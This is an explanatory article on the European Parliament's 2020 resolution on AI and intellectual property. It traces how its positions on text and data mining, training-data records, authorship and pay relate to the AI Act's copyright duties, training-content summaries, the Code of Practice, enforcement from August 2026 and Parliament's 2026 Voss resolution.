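# Stéphane Séjourné's 2020 report on AI and intellectual property and its legacy in EU copyright rules for generative AI

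## What did the 2020 resolution say about copyright and AI?

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies. It covers patents, trade secrets, trade marks and data as well as copyright, and it has no legal force. Although Members voted on it two years before ChatGPT made generative AI a mass product, its copyright passages deal with questions that EU law now has to answer: whether developers may copy protected works to train their systems, how authors can find out when this happens, and who owns what a machine produces.

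Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, was the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur. He wrote the draft and negotiated it with a "shadow" rapporteur from each of the other groups. Parltrack, a site that collects Parliament's procedural records, lists six shadows, including the German Social Democrat Tiemo Wölken and Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens. The committees for the internal market, transport and culture sent opinions, and members tabled 312 amendments, 142 of them in Legal Affairs.

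### What an own-initiative report can do

Normally, only the Commission can propose an EU law. In an own-initiative report, a committee of Parliament takes up a subject without a Commission proposal, and the full Parliament then votes on the committee's text as a resolution. Parliament can use this procedure to state its position and to press the Commission for studies, clarifications or new rules. The resolution cannot create rights or duties, and no court or company has to follow it. The International Trademark Association, which had sought some of the provisions, described the text in *IP Rights and AI* (2020) as a non-binding set of political recommendations for the AI law that the Commission was then preparing.

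Parliament can use a stronger version of the procedure under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets it formally request a legislative proposal and requires the Commission to give reasons if it declines. Parliament made such requests on the same day in two sister resolutions, one on AI ethics and one on civil liability for AI. Séjourné's text contains no such request. The request for a regulation quoted in *EP’s Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*, a legal commentary on all three texts, comes from the other two.

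The European Parliament's summary, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), records that members passed Séjourné's resolution by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2020) lists 19 acts from that week's session, one of them legislative. Séjourné's resolution was among the other 18, which the secretariat invited the member states to "take note" of. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat whose liability resolution is listed directly before this one, had also tabled 23 amendments to Séjourné's draft. He was later rapporteur for Parliament's 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI.

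### The text and data mining exception

The resolution relies on the 2019 Copyright Directive, then a year old. Copying a protected work normally requires the rights holder's permission, but two articles of the directive make exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 is much broader and lets anyone mine material for any purpose, provided they have lawful access to it, according to LIBER's *Copyright & Licensing*, a guide for research libraries. Rights holders can opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving their rights, by machine-readable means in the case of online content. They cannot opt out of scientific research under Article 3, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out.

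Suppose a photographer puts her pictures on a public website. A university laboratory may copy them for a research project on image recognition, even if she objects. A company may also copy them for a commercial product without paying her, unless she adds a machine-readable reservation of rights to the site. The company then needs a licence, but the laboratory still does not. Courts only later took up the question of whether training a generative model counts as "mining".

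### The seven positions

The adopted text has 23 numbered paragraphs. Before them come 11 lettered recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which Parliament gives its reasons. Seven positions in it, here from the Dutch version, the European Parliament's *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020), matter for the later debate:

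1. The existing copyright exceptions, TDM included, are the yardstick for AI's use of protected works (paragraph 17).
2. Auditable records of the data that go into AI could help to trace protected works, and comprehensive information on the use of protected data is due (paragraphs 17 and 18).
3. Poor traceability may leave the human creators whose work feeds AI without fair pay (recital D).
4. AI-assisted works stay under current law, while works that AI produces autonomously might not qualify for copyright (paragraphs 14 and 15).
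5. AI should not have legal personality (paragraph 13).
6. Technical creations generated by AI should enjoy protection under intellectual property law (paragraph 15).
7. EU rules on AI should take the form of a regulation (paragraph 3).

Not much of this was in Séjourné's first version. The law firm CMS, in *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*, dates the draft to 24 April 2020 and the committee's discussion of it to 12 May. Members of the Legal Affairs Committee tabled their amendments on 27 May. Séjourné's own six amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2015(INI)*, are mostly about patents, and none addresses copyright exceptions or traceability. The new wording on those subjects came from other members. Because groups in a committee usually merge amendments into compromise texts, a match in wording shows only where a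 phrase first appeared, and the member who tabled it may not have won the argument alone.

### Training data

The April draft had a single clause on copyright and training data, in which Séjourné wrote that AI's use of copyright data "needs to be assessed in the light of" the TDM exceptions. He was far more explicit in the draft's explanatory statement, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2020) reprinted in *AI and IP frameworks in the EU*. There he described protected works as material for training AI systems that "can then generate secondary creations", including for commercial purposes, unless the rights holders had expressly reserved that use. He was thus applying Article 4, including its opt-out, to generative AI in the spring of 2020. But an explanatory statement is the rapporteur's own, and Parliament does not vote on it.

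MEPs proposed different changes to the clause. Voss wanted Parliament to rule out new exceptions. He proposed that works used as training input needed no "new policy consideration" and should stay under the current framework, "which is fit for purpose", with licences to manage their use, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2015(INI)*. In 2026 Parliament adopted a report by Voss and called current copyright law insufficient for generative AI, as the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) records. Breyer wanted the standard to include every exception and limitation in intellectual property law, not only the TDM exceptions. He also asked for fewer barriers to mining, arguing that more training data would make AI less biased. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2015(INI)* contains his proposals. Wölken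 wanted the assessment to cover datasets and metadata too, and wanted Parliament to note that the directive "does not fully clarify" how copyright protects data, according to Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2020/2015(INI)*.

Paragraph 17 has a little of each. The standard is now the existing rules on exceptions and limitations, such as TDM. Parliament called for more clarity on how copyright protects data and favoured voluntary data sharing under fair contracts, including licences. It also wanted as much non-personal data as possible to be available for training, as far as EU law allows. The paragraph drops Voss's verdict that the law was fit for purpose and his ban on new exceptions.

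Paragraph 17 gives a method for deciding whether AI training needs a licence, but not the answer. A publisher can read it as a reminder that training needs a licence wherever no exception applies, while a developer can read it as a reminder that an exception exists. Parliament did not choose between these readings, which I suspect helped the resolution win its large majority.

The adopted resolution does not mention opt-outs, and it left out two proposals about them. Parltrack's *Activities of Sabine VERHEYEN related to 2020/2015(INI)* shows that Verheyen, the German Christian Democrat who wrote the culture committee's opinion, had proposed a paragraph stressing lawful access and the right of rights holders to "pre-emptively opt-out their works". Breyer asked the Commission for guidance on making reservations of rights public in one central place, because developers might not know about reservations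 that machines cannot read. Leaving out these proposals had no legal effect, since Article 4 already gave authors the right to opt out, but the resolution therefore lacks detail on how reservations should work in practice.

### Tracing works and paying authors

The idea of keeping records came from two Social Democrats, Evelyne Gebhardt of Germany and Eva Kaili of Greece. Parltrack's *8 Amendments of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2015(INI)* and *7 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2015(INI)* contain the same proposal for "a legal requirement to maintain an auditable record of data" throughout the life of an AI system. The requirement would have applied to developers, deployers and users, in order to trace protected material and make sure that output derived from it respected its owners' rights.

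Paragraph 17 keeps the idea of auditable records but drops the requirement to keep them. Parliament said that such records of non-personal data, kept in line with data protection rules, could make it easier to trace the use of protected works and so help to protect rights holders. The paragraph does not specify who might inspect the records or in how much detail they would have to list individual works. An author would need that detail to prove that a system had used a particular book or song.

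The sentence on information in paragraph 18 dates back to Séjourné's April draft and reached the final text almost unchanged. It calls for comprehensive information to be available on the use of data protected by intellectual property rights, particularly in dealings between online platforms and businesses. That qualifier points more to the platform economy of 2020, in which sellers depended on online marketplaces, than to authors and AI developers. It takes a generous reading to find a general duty of transparency about training data in the sentence.

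Parliament came closest to the present dispute over payment in recital D, which closely follows wording proposed by Gebhardt and Kaili. It warned that AI may make it hard to trace intellectual property rights and apply them to AI output, and that this may keep human creators from fair pay when their original work powers the technology. The diagnosis holds up well for a 2020 text, but it appears only in a recital, and no numbered paragraph adds a levy, a licence scheme or any other claim to money. Gebhardt and Kaili also wanted Parliament to insist that promoting AI must not harm creators whose works developers use in training. Paragraph 6 keeps the warning about human creators' interests but drops the part about training.

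### Who owns what a machine makes

The committee reversed Séjourné's draft position on authorship. He had proposed treating certain AI-generated works as "equivalent to intellectual works", which could therefore be protected by copyright. The copyright would belong to the person who prepared and lawfully published the work, unless the technology's designer had reserved that use. In the explanatory statement, he conceded that the EU's originality requirement could be an obstacle, because a work must bear the stamp of its author's personality. But he saw a trend towards judging the creative result rather than the creative process, and cited the "Next Rembrandt", a painting that a computer generated from digitised copies of 346 works by Rembrandt. He also argued that performers get their own rights only if the work they perform is protected by copyright, so a musician who played an unprotected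 AI composition might have no rights in the performance.

Breyer took the opposite view, arguing that intellectual creation belongs to natural persons, so what robots and AI produce "shall not be eligible" for copyright. He also argued that authors with fragile incomes should not have to compete with a new class of protected machine works. Wölken took a position in between. He would have kept protection for works made with the assistance of AI and advised caution about anything AI generates entirely by itself. Voss was closer to Séjourné and would have extended the draft to cover patents and ownership by companies.

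The adopted paragraph 15 uses Breyer's reasoning in more cautious wording. Parliament wrote that works created autonomously by artificial agents and robots *might not* qualify for copyright, because originality is tied to a natural person and intellectual creation to the author's personality. It also asked the Commission to support uniform EU rules for AI-generated works in case they did qualify. Parliament therefore leaned against copyright for autonomous works without ruling it out. Renew told the press that autonomous works should be eligible for protection, but Parliament took that view only of technical creations.

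The resolution is firmer on AI-assisted works. Under paragraph 14, current law continues to apply where an author uses AI only as a tool, wording that closely follows another of Verheyen's amendments. Séjourné's draft had admitted that the distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated works is "sometimes difficult" to draw. Voss proposed calling it important instead, and the adopted recital J does so without explaining how to draw it. If someone types a short instruction into an image generator and picks the best of twenty results, the image could fall into either category. The closest the resolution comes to guidance is paragraph 9, where Parliament asked for more research on how to evaluate human input.

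Paragraph 15 also sets a condition on ownership. Any rights in an AI-generated work should go only to the natural or legal persons who lawfully created it, and only if the owners of any protected material used had given permission, unless a copyright exception or limitation applies. The European Parliament's summary omits the last clause, which changes the meaning considerably. Suppose that Article 4 covers training and that the photographer from the earlier example has not reserved her rights. A company may then train an image generator on her pictures, and a customer who makes a new picture with it needs no permission from her to hold whatever rights exist in that picture. Under the summary's wording, the customer would need permission from her and from every other photographer in the training data. The amendment by Gebhardt and Kaili that introduced the condition already included the exception.

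### Technical creations, legal personality and the form of the law

Séjourné's draft had dealt with technical and artistic creations together. The final text separates them, and Parliament insisted that technical creations must be protected to encourage investment and give inventors and businesses legal certainty. It did not say which right would protect them. Patents are the obvious candidate, but a patent application has to name an inventor, and in paragraph 14 Parliament listed inventorship among the unsolved problems.

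Paragraph 13 rejects legal personality for AI, so the machine itself could not fill the gap. Séjourné's first draft already included this position, and Wölken added the argument that legal personality would weaken the incentives of human creators. In its 2017 resolution on robotics, Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The 2020 text cites that resolution, at Breyer's suggestion, but does not adopt the idea.

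Voss proposed the call for a regulation, and paragraph 3 nearly copies his amendment. He wanted to keep the digital single market from splitting into national versions, and a regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to write its own law. His proposal concerned AI rules in general. The copyright exceptions mentioned in paragraph 17 are in a directive, so even with a single EU law on AI, 27 national copyright laws would still govern how developers copy works for training.

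## How much of the resolution can be found in the AI Act and its Code of Practice?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, contains provisions similar to two of Parliament's copyright positions. It treats the existing copyright exceptions as the test for AI training, and it requires developers to publish some information about their training data. It is also a regulation, the form Parliament wanted. The Act does not cover pay for authors, the ownership of machine-made works or the protection of technical creations. There is little evidence that even the two similar provisions came from the 2020 resolution.

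### From the 2021 proposal to the final law

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it cited the resolution in a footnote to the explanatory memorandum of *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), alongside Parliament's other recent texts on AI. But it discussed only one of these texts at any length, the ethics resolution, which formally requested legislation. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the law, similarly distinguishes Parliament's "legislative" resolutions from its recommendations on intellectual property and other fields.

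The resolution's only documented link to the AI Act is to the proposal, which contained no rules for authors and no copyright duty for AI training. The proposal dealt mainly with risky uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and mentioned intellectual property mostly to protect developers' own rights from disclosure rules. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to document where their training data came from, but only so that authorities could check it for quality and bias.

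The Commission's intellectual property action plan of November 2020 is also weak evidence of the resolution's influence. AI4Media's *Intellectual property rights in AI initiatives* places the plan directly after the resolution and finds the same objectives in both, including uniform standards across the EU, but aims this general could easily have arisen independently.

The disclosure duty appeared only in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Verge reported in April that it was a late addition to the draft, made when companies such as OpenAI were refusing to detail their training data. On 14 June, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position would have required providers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyright-protected data they had used for training. Complying would have been difficult because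 copyright arises without registration, so a developer with billions of texts and pictures cannot easily tell which of them are protected.

The final law avoids this problem because its summary covers all training content, protected or not. Article 53(1) puts two copyright duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model:

- Under point (c), the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect opt-outs from the general TDM exception, using state-of-the-art technology where needed.
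- Under point (d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary has to follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

Four recitals explain the duties. Recital 105 restates the existing rules on permission, exceptions and opt-outs. According to recital 106, anyone who places a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy, wherever the training took place. Recital 107 calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and recital 108 rules out a work-by-work check by the AI Office.

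Recital 105 closely resembles paragraph 17 of the 2020 resolution, but both restate the 2019 Copyright Directive, which is enough to explain the similarity. The Act's summary of training content and the auditable records proposed in 2020 are both meant to help rights holders find out about the use of their works. Some of the same people were also involved in both texts, including Voss, who wrote the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the AI Act. The earlier debate may well have prepared MEPs for the later one, but that is an inference, and the timing suggests that ChatGPT was the immediate cause of the Act's copyright rules. On opt-outs, the Act is closer to the proposals by Verheyen and Breyer that Parliament left out in 2020 than to the resolution itself.

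### What a provider must disclose

The usefulness of the summary depends on the template, which the Commission published only nine days before the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must cover every stage of training, from initial training on raw data to final fine-tuning. They may leave out material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question. Open-source developers, whom the Act exempts from some other duties, must also publish a summary.

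A provider first identifies itself and the model, and gives the approximate amount of each type of data. The ranges are extremely wide. For text there are three: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Two models in the middle range could differ in training data by a factor of 10,000. The provider then goes through its sources:

| Source of the data | What the summary must contain |
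|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether licences exist, and for what type of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites scraped by or for the provider | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; dates; a description of the content; a list of the top domains |
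| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, or a description if they are not on the market |
| Anything else | A description in words |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider trained on public collections containing 1 billion images in total, it would have to name each collection with more than 30 million. The last part of the template covers opt-outs and the removal of illegal material.

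The Commission considered trade secrets when it decided how much detail providers must give about each source. It requires very little about licensed data because the rights holders, as parties to the contracts, already know about them. This reasoning is less convincing when a picture agency has signed on behalf of thousands of photographers. Providers can also keep secret the exact mix of their sources, how they select and filter data, and which individual works they used.

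### Could a photographer find her pictures?

A provider must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Suppose a large provider's crawler has collected training material from 2 million domains. The provider must name 10% of them, or 200,000. A small company with the same 2 million domains must name only 1,000, the upper limit for small companies, because 5% would be 100,000. A photographer has 300 pictures on her own website, which ranks 700,000th, so she will not find it on either list. If it ranked 150,000th, she would find it on the large provider's list, but she still could not tell which of her pictures the provider had used.

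Her chances also depend on where she publishes. The list contains only main domain names, such as "example.com". If her portfolio is a page on a hosting service, she will see at most the name of the service, which all its customers share. She may be better off if the provider used a large public dataset instead of scraping her site itself, because the summary then has to name the dataset, and she may be able to search it for her pictures.

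MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. The calculation above takes 10% of the *number* of domains, which is the more natural reading. But the rule could also be read as requiring a list of only the largest domains that together supply 10% of the *content*. If a few large platforms supplied most of the material, that list might be very short.

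If a domain is missing from the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped it for training. But this is voluntary, so the company can decline to answer the photographer.

This public document is too coarse to trace a work, and it falls well short of the auditable records that Gebhardt and Kaili proposed in 2020. The AI Act's closest equivalent is the technical documentation that most providers must keep and give to the AI Office on request. It covers where the data came from and how the provider selected them, but it is confidential and authors have no right to see it. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) adds that the AI Office largely has to trust what providers write there about filtering, since it has no routine technical check.

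### The Code of Practice

Outsiders can learn something about past training from the summary. The other duty, the copyright policy under Article 53(1)(c), covers how a company collects data. Providers can use the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The copyright chapter has five measures.

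Measure 1.1 of the Code commits a signatory to write down its copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone in the company responsible for it. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but does not require it.

Under Measure 1.2, which covers lawful access, a signatory's crawlers may not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and they must avoid sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have identified as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Crawlers could still collect material from a pirate site that no court or authority has identified yet.

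Under Measure 1.3, signatories' crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not access. They must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs that are technically mature and widely used. Signatories have to give rights holders information about their crawlers, and those that run a search engine should make sure that publishers don't lose their place in search results by opting out of AI training. Otherwise, a news publisher would have to choose between protecting its articles and having readers find them.

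It is still unclear which signals count beyond robots.txt. In *Key Issues* (2026), an October submission to the Commission, Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard and that existing tools are not respected. It proposes a standard and an EU register of opt-outs. The technology industry opposes mandatory tools. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, warns that badly designed ones could make AI development much harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards.

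Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply only when a signatory crawls the web or has someone crawl it on its behalf. If a signatory downloads a dataset that somebody else compiled for other purposes, the measures do not cover how that person collected the data, although copyright law still applies.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories must take technical precautions against model output that infringes copyright by reproducing training material, and must forbid infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, where the developer has little control over users, a warning in the documentation is enough. Measure 1.5 requires a contact point for rights holders and a complaints procedure for breaches of the chapter. Complaints must be precise and well supported, which is difficult for an author who cannot find out whether a company used her work.

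The Commission's August 2025 list had 26 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was among them. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach.

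A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 53. It has to show in some other way that it has an adequate copyright policy. The Code does not affect the summary, because the template is mandatory for everyone, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear. Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that authors can still sue a signatory for infringement in national courts.

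### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could not enforce any of this, and most large developers made little effort with the summary. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both published only very brief descriptions of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, all from smaller developers such as Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Microsoft had a similar document for its Phi-4 model but did not call it a public summary. In March, Tech Policy Press suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* that companies were taking advantage of the delay in enforcement.

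That delay ended on 2 August 2026. As Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps in the summary if the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, but they must state and justify those gaps.

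Shortly before enforcement began, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the AI Office to begin with priorities such as safety and security, but copyright was also part of the first round. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and it opened a complaint tool. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the requests covered copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026) that more than 30 providers received requests, and that the copyright questions were aimed especially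 at those that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had published no summary.

Enforcement, or the prospect of it, seems to have had an effect. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had counted 39 public summaries by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026) and 80 by December (*GPAI Training Transparency*). The lab lists another 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, need a summary and have none, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

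The contents are much less encouraging. In August, the lab reported that no provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated versions they had used, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and a website owner needs those names to block them. The photographer in the example would have learned nothing about her own site from these documents, even if it had been one of the largest in the training data.

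The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. By December, every graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and Meta had refused, so signing evidently made no difference to this grade. The grades call for some caution because the lab chose its own weights and counts optional fields as mandatory, so a poor grade does not prove a breach. A missing list of domains is more serious, unless the provider did no scraping.

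### Objections from rights holders and developers

Rights holders object that even a complete summary would be too coarse. In July 2025, a broad coalition of creative industry organisations called the Commission's package a missed opportunity. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* makes a similar complaint from outside the industry. Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the AI Office settled for broad ranges. The lack of detail matters because, as Matulionyte explains in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, authors have to prove that a company used their work to win an infringement case. They also need to know this to negotiate a licence.

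The Commission replies that the law requires only a "summary", and that a template requiring a list of individual works would go beyond it. This reading of Article 53 and recital 107 is hard to fault, but it doesn't solve the authors' problem. The Commission also refers rights holders to other remedies, such as the right to information in the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. However, that right applies in the context of infringement proceedings, so an author may have to go to court to get the evidence she needs to decide whether a case is worth bringing.

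Developers object that disclosure is burdensome and exposes their secrets. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. A full list of sources could show competitors how to build a similar model. The Commission can point to the wide ranges, the minimal entries for licensed data and the shorter domain list for small companies.

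The published summaries also weaken the argument about burden. The best grades went to small or public-interest developers, including Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative, which have far fewer lawyers than Google. Their example is weaker evidence on secrecy, because developers that train on open data reveal little by listing it. Bria AI, which also scored well, uses only licensed data and so has little to disclose. A company whose advantage lies in what it chose to scrape has more to lose from disclosure, but the template already allows it to leave 90% of its scraped domains off the list.

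## What did Parliament ask for in 2026, and what has the Commission done?

On 10 March 2026 Parliament asked for a list of every protected work used to train a generative model, and a rule to help authors in court when a company does not supply one. This is far stricter than the AI Act, which lets a company leave most of its sources out of the public summary of its training data. Axel Voss drafted the resolution for the Legal Affairs Committee, and members adopted it by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. The Commission has since replied and held a consultation, but by early December it had not proposed a law.

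Work on the Voss report began in 2025, and at the committee's request Parliament's policy department commissioned a study, Lucchi's *Generative AI and copyright*. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from 25 February 2026. The plenary adopted its recitals on the list of works and on the rule for court cases unchanged. Other passages seem to have been negotiated. Paragraph 21, for example, only asks the Commission to examine whether payment for past use is possible, but the same sentence specifies how long "such an obligation" should last, so an earlier version was presumably stricter.

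Like the 2020 resolution, the 2026 text has no legal force and is not a formal request for legislation under Article 225. Of the members who voted or abstained, 74% supported it, down from 89% in 2020. Votes against rose only from 66 to 71, but abstentions rose from 12 to 88.

The preamble of the European Parliament's adopted text cites the 2020 resolution, which is the only earlier Parliament resolution in a list of more than 30 laws, treaties and reports. The link is weak, because no recital or paragraph discusses the 2020 resolution. Voss knew that resolution well, having tabled amendments to its draft, but the citation doesn't show that any of the 2026 demands came from it.

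### Training and the exceptions

In 2020 Parliament used the existing copyright exceptions as the standard for AI. In 2026 it called the 2019 directive's application to generative AI ambiguous and said current law was insufficient for licensing works (paragraphs 1 and 2). It also described current opt-out systems as "often impractical" (recital K).

Under paragraph 3, any exception must pass the "three-step test" of international copyright law, which means it may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Parliament added that "lawful access", the condition for text and data mining, excludes pirated copies. On this reading, a company that downloads a novel from a pirate library cannot rely on Article 4, even if the novelist never opted out.

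Parliament still did not say whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. It called such training "a specific form of use" whose legal conditions need clarification (recital U). It also did not quite decide whether it wanted a new law. It called for an additional legal framework (paragraph 2) but asked the Commission to assess the existing rules "without presupposing the need for legislative revision" (paragraph 15), so members who wanted legislation and members who wanted to wait could both vote for the text.

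### An itemised list and a presumption of use

Under recital Y, providers would have to name every protected work in their training data in an "itemised list". The duty would also cover material that a finished system looks up while answering a question, as in retrieval-augmented generation, where the system searches for web pages or documents and bases its answer on them. The Commission's template leaves this material out. Both the model's developer and other companies that use the model in their own products would have to comply.

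Providers would give their documentation to a trusted intermediary. Parliament suggested the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks and designs. The office would then notify rights holders that a company had used their work (recital Z). The photographer from the earlier example would receive a notice about her pictures and would no longer have to look for her website among thousands of domains.

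This is much stricter than the optional records in the 2020 resolution, and closer to the legal requirement that Gebhardt and Kaili had wanted. It also brings back the problem that lawmakers avoided in the AI Act, because a provider would have to work out which of its texts and pictures are protected, and EUIPO would have to find out who owns them. A provider could list everything to be safe, but EUIPO would then need a way to match the items on an enormous list with their owners.

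The itemised list also appears only in a recital. In paragraph 12, Parliament asked more loosely for "source documentation" and wanted the Commission to take account of trade secrets, although it said in recital Y that information about other people's content is not a trade secret.

The sanction, in paragraph 24, is a rebuttable presumption of use. Suppose the photographer sues a company that has disclosed nothing. At present she generally has to prove that it copied her pictures. Under the presumption, the court would assume that it had unless the company proved otherwise. If she won, the company would also pay her reasonable legal costs. The company could presumably still win if Article 4 covers the training and she had not opted out, because the use would then not be infringement.

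The presumption would apply to providers that have not fully complied with the "transparency obligations set out in this resolution", but a resolution cannot impose obligations. The Commission would first have to turn the itemised list into law or tie the presumption to the AI Act's summary. Using the summary would be far easier, but a company could then avoid the presumption by publishing a summary that does not identify any individual pictures.

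### Opt-outs, licences and payment for past use

In paragraph 10, Parliament proposed something close to the central place for opt-outs that Breyer had wanted in 2020. EUIPO would manage a list of opt-outs in a small number of standard machine-readable formats, and earlier opt-outs would remain valid. For now, Parliament wants the Commission to assess whether such tools are necessary and feasible.

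In its 2020 resolution, Parliament warned about fair pay but proposed no scheme for providing it. In 2026 it asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences, sector by sector (paragraph 9). A collective management society, like those that collect royalties for songwriters, negotiates on behalf of many members. A photographers' society could license millions of pictures to an AI company in a single contract and divide the money among its members. Individual photographers could refuse to take part.

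In paragraph 21 Parliament asked the Commission to look for a way to provide immediate, fair and proportionate payment for works that AI companies had already used, since future licences would not cover that use. In the same paragraph it rejected a global licence that would let AI companies train their models for a flat rate. Parliament wanted rights holders and providers to negotiate a price that reflects the value of the content. Its objection is understandable, since a flat rate could apply the same terms to a news agency's archive and a folder of holiday photos. But negotiation favours rights holders who are large or well organised. A flat-rate fund might be a better way to pay authors who belong to no collecting society and whose work nobody can trace.

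### Models trained abroad, and deepfakes

Copyright is territorial, so whether a copy is lawful normally depends on the law of the country where it is made. A company could therefore train a model in a country with permissive rules and then sell it in Europe. The AI Act addresses this by requiring providers to have a copyright policy, but Parliament went further in paragraph 16. It asked for EU copyright law to apply to the training of any generative model offered in the EU, and for models to be barred from the market if their providers did not comply with that law.

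If the photographer has opted out and a company trains on her pictures outside the EU, the company would lose access to European customers, even if the copying was legal where it happened. Parliament presented this as an interpretation of the existing principle of territoriality and referred to recital 106 of the AI Act. But it wrote in its own recital AH that the principle "must be adapted", which sounds much more like a change in the law. The best argument for the change is fair competition, because developers that train in Europe already have to follow EU copyright law and would otherwise have a reason to train elsewhere.

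The 2020 resolution treated deepfakes mainly as a means of mass manipulation. In paragraph 27 of the new text, Parliament turned to the people whom deepfakes imitate, including performers, and asked the Commission to investigate protection against imitating a person's face, body or voice without consent. The Voss report deals with copyright, so it leaves out the patents, technical creations and legal personality that took up much of the 2020 text. On machine-made works, Parliament kept the principle of human authorship.

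### Supporters and critics

Creators' organisations were delighted with the vote. The composers' alliance ECSA (2026) praised Voss and the other negotiators the same day and asked the Commission to take the recommendations into account. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI and copyright* that MEPs had sided with the cultural sector against technology companies. The report is most convincing on the burden of proof. Only the provider knows what it copied, so it makes sense to place that burden on a provider that will not disclose it.

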